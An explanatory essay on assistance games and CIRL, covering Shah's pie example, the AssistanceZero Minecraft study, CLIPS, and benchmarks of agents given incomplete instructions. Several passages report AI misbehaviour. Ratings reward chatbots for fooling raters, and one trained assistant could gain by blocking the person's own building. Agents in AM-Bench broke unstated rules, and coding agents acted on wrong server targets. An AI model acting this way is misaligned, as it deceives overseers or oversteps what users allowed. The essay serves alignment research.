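One way to build a helpful robot is to have one part work out what the person wants and a separate part act on the answer. Rohin Shah, lead author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), calls this design reward learning. In the alternative, which he calls assistance, a single planner does both jobs, as in a CIRL game. On the podcast TalkRL, he explained the difference with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry,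 but all three pies use the same crust.

Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 9 to Alice, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The crust and the filling each take an hour to make. Each hour she waits after coming home lowers the total by 2.

| Plan | Expected worth |
| --- | --- |
| Guess a filling and finish before she gets home | 9/3 = 3 |
| Wait for her, ask, then make the whole pie | 9 − 4 = 5 |
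| Make the crust, wait for her, ask, then add the filling | 9 − 2 = 7 |

A robot with separate parts for learning and acting can't produce the last plan, in which it acts, asks, and then acts on the answer. The acting part plans as if the robot will never learn anything more, so it assigns no value to a crust without a filling. Shah said that alternating between the two parts, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem either.

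A single planner also asks better questions. A robot built only to learn θ might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed, because either answer would tell it something about her preferences. A robot that plans its questions together with its actions would not ask about Martians unless they seemed likely to arrive. It can also help in the middle of a task. If it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake the whole pie and help only with the next one.

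These advantages disappear if all communication between the person and the robot happens before the robot starts acting, because the two designs are then equivalent. The single planner also needs far more computation, since it has to solve the POMDP described earlier. Shah said the 2020 paper examined what an optimal assistant would do and did not address how to build one.

### What ratings reward

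Chatbots learn much of their behaviour from human ratings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training discourages chatbots from asking questions or hedging, because the usual method rewards each reply separately.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for "a short speech for Saturday". Of the people who ask for this, 70% want a wedding toast and the rest want a eulogy. Raters give 10 points for the right speech, 0 for the wrong one, and 4 for a reply that only asks which he needs. Writing a toast earns 7 points on average, so the chatbot learns to guess. If the score covered the whole conversation and deducted 1 point for the trouble of answering a question, asking first would earn 9.

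Laidlaw and colleagues add that raters can be fooled, so their feedback rewards a chatbot for seeming helpful. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, regardless of what she thinks of the result. Shah pointed out, however, that learning from feedback is a way to train a system, while assistance describes how the finished system behaves, so feedback could also train an assistant that asks rather than guesses.

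### An assistant that builds houses

Laidlaw and colleagues created a large assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, to find out whether such a game could be solved. The person knows which house she wants, and the assistant has to help her build it without seeing the plan. The site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while most earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1. The assistant can do some jobs with little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it.

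Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could build a house when it had the plan, but without the plan it built nothing. A block with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. Early in training most blocks are wrong, so the assistant learns to build nothing before it has learned to predict the house. The best variant of PPO built 7.2% of the house. It rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by keeping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

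Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network uses everything that has happened so far to predict the block type at each position, the person's next action and the reward still to come, and to suggest actions for the assistant. The search then simulates an action, draws the person's response from the predictions, and averages the reward over the houses that still seem possible. It feeds the new history back into the network and repeats the process. Each simulated response changes the predicted house, so the search can take account of what the assistant would learn from the person. AssistanceZero is therefore an approximate version of Shah's single planner.

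The network also replaces Bayes' rule, which would need a probability for every possible house. The network needs only 11,000 numbers, ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions. These are enough to calculate the expected reward because each block earns its reward separately. Few wishes outside Minecraft can be divided into parts that are rewarded separately.

Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with a simulated person and tested it on houses that it had not seen in training:

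| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with its search switched off after training, so its advantage came from what the network had learned rather than from extra computation before each move.

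### Finding a realistic simulated person

These results depend on how the simulated person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways to model that person. Two models learned to build by reinforcement learning. One used PPO in a form that approximates the Boltzmann model, and the other used AlphaZero. Three models imitated five people who were recorded in 18 sessions, building alone in half and with an experienced player's help in the rest. The other three used piKL, which searches for good moves but favours those a person would be likely to make.

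The table shows the best imitation model and the best piKL model. Prediction error measures how badly each model predicted the moves of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
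| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The PPO and AlphaZero models built much faster than real people, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other models. This is evidence against relying on the Boltzmann model. The imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real people. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best, so, as in Milli and Dragan's kitchen example, the model that predicted behaviour best was not the most useful one.

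### Tests with human builders

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an AssistanceZero assistant, trained with piKL, by having 16 people build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it once each alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a program trained to imitate such an expert. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator.

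Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others. In one example, it had built the walls too high and inferred the right height after the participant broke a single block. The gardening robot in the earlier example needed four objections because it assigned almost all probability to the wrong goal, whereas AssistanceZero still assigned some probability to lower walls.

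The imitator was a weak baseline because it had only about nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from, though it was also trained on 10,000 simulated sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The study therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than training on ratings.

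The AssistanceZero experiment tests a central claim of CIRL, that an assistant that plans around its uncertainty about the goal can help real people. But the game was designed to satisfy several of the model's assumptions. Participants followed a transparent blueprint that showed exactly what to build and never changed. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant was unlikely to meet a goal very different from those it trained on. The simulated person also did not explicitly work out what the assistant believed. AssistanceZero is therefore trained as a best response to a fixed model of a person, which leaves out the part of CIRL in which the person adapts their teaching to the assistant.

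### Combining words with actions

The participants could communicate with AssistanceZero only by building, but people usually prefer to say what they want. They also leave out whatever seems obvious from the situation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest three of each.

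Their program, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and that her request mentions part of it. For every possible goal, it works out such a plan and calculates how likely her actions would be. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to use those words if she had that plan in mind. If her actions a and words u depend on each other only through her plan, the calculation for goals with one plan each is

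P(θ|a,u) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(u|θ).

Suppose a woman in a maze wants one of four gems, which are equally likely at first. Her steps are twice as likely if she wants one of the gems on the left (yellow or green) as if she wants one on the right (blue or red). She then asks for a red key, which she would do with probability 0.4 if she wanted the yellow or blue gem and 0.05 if she wanted the green or red one. The probability that she wants the yellow gem is 33% given only her steps, 44% given only her words, and 59% given both.

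CLIPS must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the goal of the person it is helping. If it did, it might conclude from having stood still so far that she wants something she can get without help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems, each with a simulated person. They also asked 100 people to judge some of the maze problems. In the table, precision is the share of an assistant's chosen actions that were among the best ways to help.

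| Judge | Maze: probability given to the true goal | Maze: precision | Household: probability given to the true goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

Comparing the versions of CLIPS is a fair test of one part of the theory, because they differ only in what they can observe. CLIPS did much worse with either source of information alone. The low score of GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images, is poor evidence about current models, especially since it saw only the final frame of each scene. The problems were also small enough for CLIPS to list every possible goal.

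CLIPS can help before it is sure of the goal. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. But it never asks her which door she means, because it chooses each action as if her goal will be revealed right after, and so assigns no value to asking. Such a planner would make Alice's pie crust, which suits every filling, and then wait for her to name a filling instead of asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over future beliefs instead, as a full solution of the assistance game would.

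### When a request leaves something out

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, often receive incomplete requests. Recent studies of how agents handle these requests illustrate the problem that CIRL describes, but they don't test its solution because they don't compare agents trained on assistance games with other agents.

People leave things out even when they know exactly what they want. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

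Some users add missing information once they have seen an answer. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report. In 203 cases a researcher reworded a question after reading the answer, and in 176 of these the final version included information missing from the first. The most common addition was the scope of the question, such as a period or a place, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer.

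Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three standard collections and gave both versions to three agents. Removing a single key detail, such as a technical term, made the answers significantly less useful for the original question. The answers were still as well supported by their sources as before, so a user who checked the citations would not have noticed the problem. The agents' search terms also came less from the user's question and more from what the models had learned in training. In CIRL terms, the agents relied more on their prior, which is reasonable when evidence is scarce, but their prior often did not match what the user wanted. They also often went ahead without asking, even when they detected that something was missing.

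In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which gaps in instructions do the most harm. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a directory. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or unstated. Five language models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

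An unclear goal lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, though some of these runs stopped because the agent asked a question and never received an answer. Unclear context mainly made the agents do more work. Unclear constraints lowered task completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended rules fell by 73 points. Since nobody had told the agents about these rules, the drop shows how often they did something the user would have forbidden, not how often they misread their instructions. The robot that drove through lava because Alice had not thought to mention it made the same kind of mistake.

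In CIRL, whether an assistant should ask before acting depends on both its uncertainty and the damage a mistake could do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is about to restart the wrong server, and asking reduces the reward by 1. If the mistake would reduce it by 5, the expected loss is 0.5 and the agent should go ahead. If the mistake would reduce it by 500, the expected loss is 50 and the agent should ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 69 families of server maintenance tasks based on real incidents. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Cues about how much an action could affect had only a weak effect on their behaviour. The risk of agents doing more than the task allowed was greatest where they could operate the controls of running systems.

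### Training a model to ask

An agent that asks questions has to notice that information is missing, choose a useful question, and use the answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these steps separately in *Ambig-SWE* by removing information from software problems. The models struggled with the first step because they had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

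Huang and colleagues estimated how much their agents' questions could have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Suppose an agent asks in 30% of runs, succeeds in 10% of those, and would succeed in 80% with complete information. The estimated gain is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 21 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the user's answer would supply all the missing information.

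By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish many tasks they had left incomplete but would have prevented few rule violations. Under the formula, this could be because agents seldom asked when a constraint was unclear, or because those that asked were mostly not the ones that broke the rules. Neither would be surprising, since an agent that has not considered that a rule might exist will not ask about it. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so training the model is not the only way to change it.

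An assistant can sometimes do as well with fewer questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete software tasks, rewarding questions that mattered for the task and that the user could probably answer. CLARITI matched GPT-5's performance, at 36.8%, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. This fits Shah's prediction that a good assistant asks only what affects its plans. Considering whether the user can answer goes beyond basic CIRL, which assumes that the person always knows θ.

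Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more complete solution, training language models on an assistance game played in conversation. The actions would be messages, the state would be the conversation so far, and Θ would be a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play a person with one of these tasks. Another would read the task description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the score would cover the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less by fooling the simulated person, because the judge would know the real task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge.

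The proposal still depends on a good simulated person. In Minecraft, the choice of human model made a large difference, and the best ones needed recordings of real people. A language model that plays a user may state its task more completely than people do, which would give the assistant too little practice in asking questions. The written descriptions could also omit something that real users care about, and then the judge would not detect when the assistant ignored it.

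In 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cited two algorithms for assistance games that work well in practice, AssistanceZero and the earlier method by Malik and colleagues. Neither has been applied to open conversation. To test the proposal directly, researchers could train two copies of one language model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on the conversational game. Real users would then give both copies incompletely specified tasks and answer their questions. Counting the questions, finished tasks and broken rules would show whether the second copy asked when it mattered or merely asked more often.
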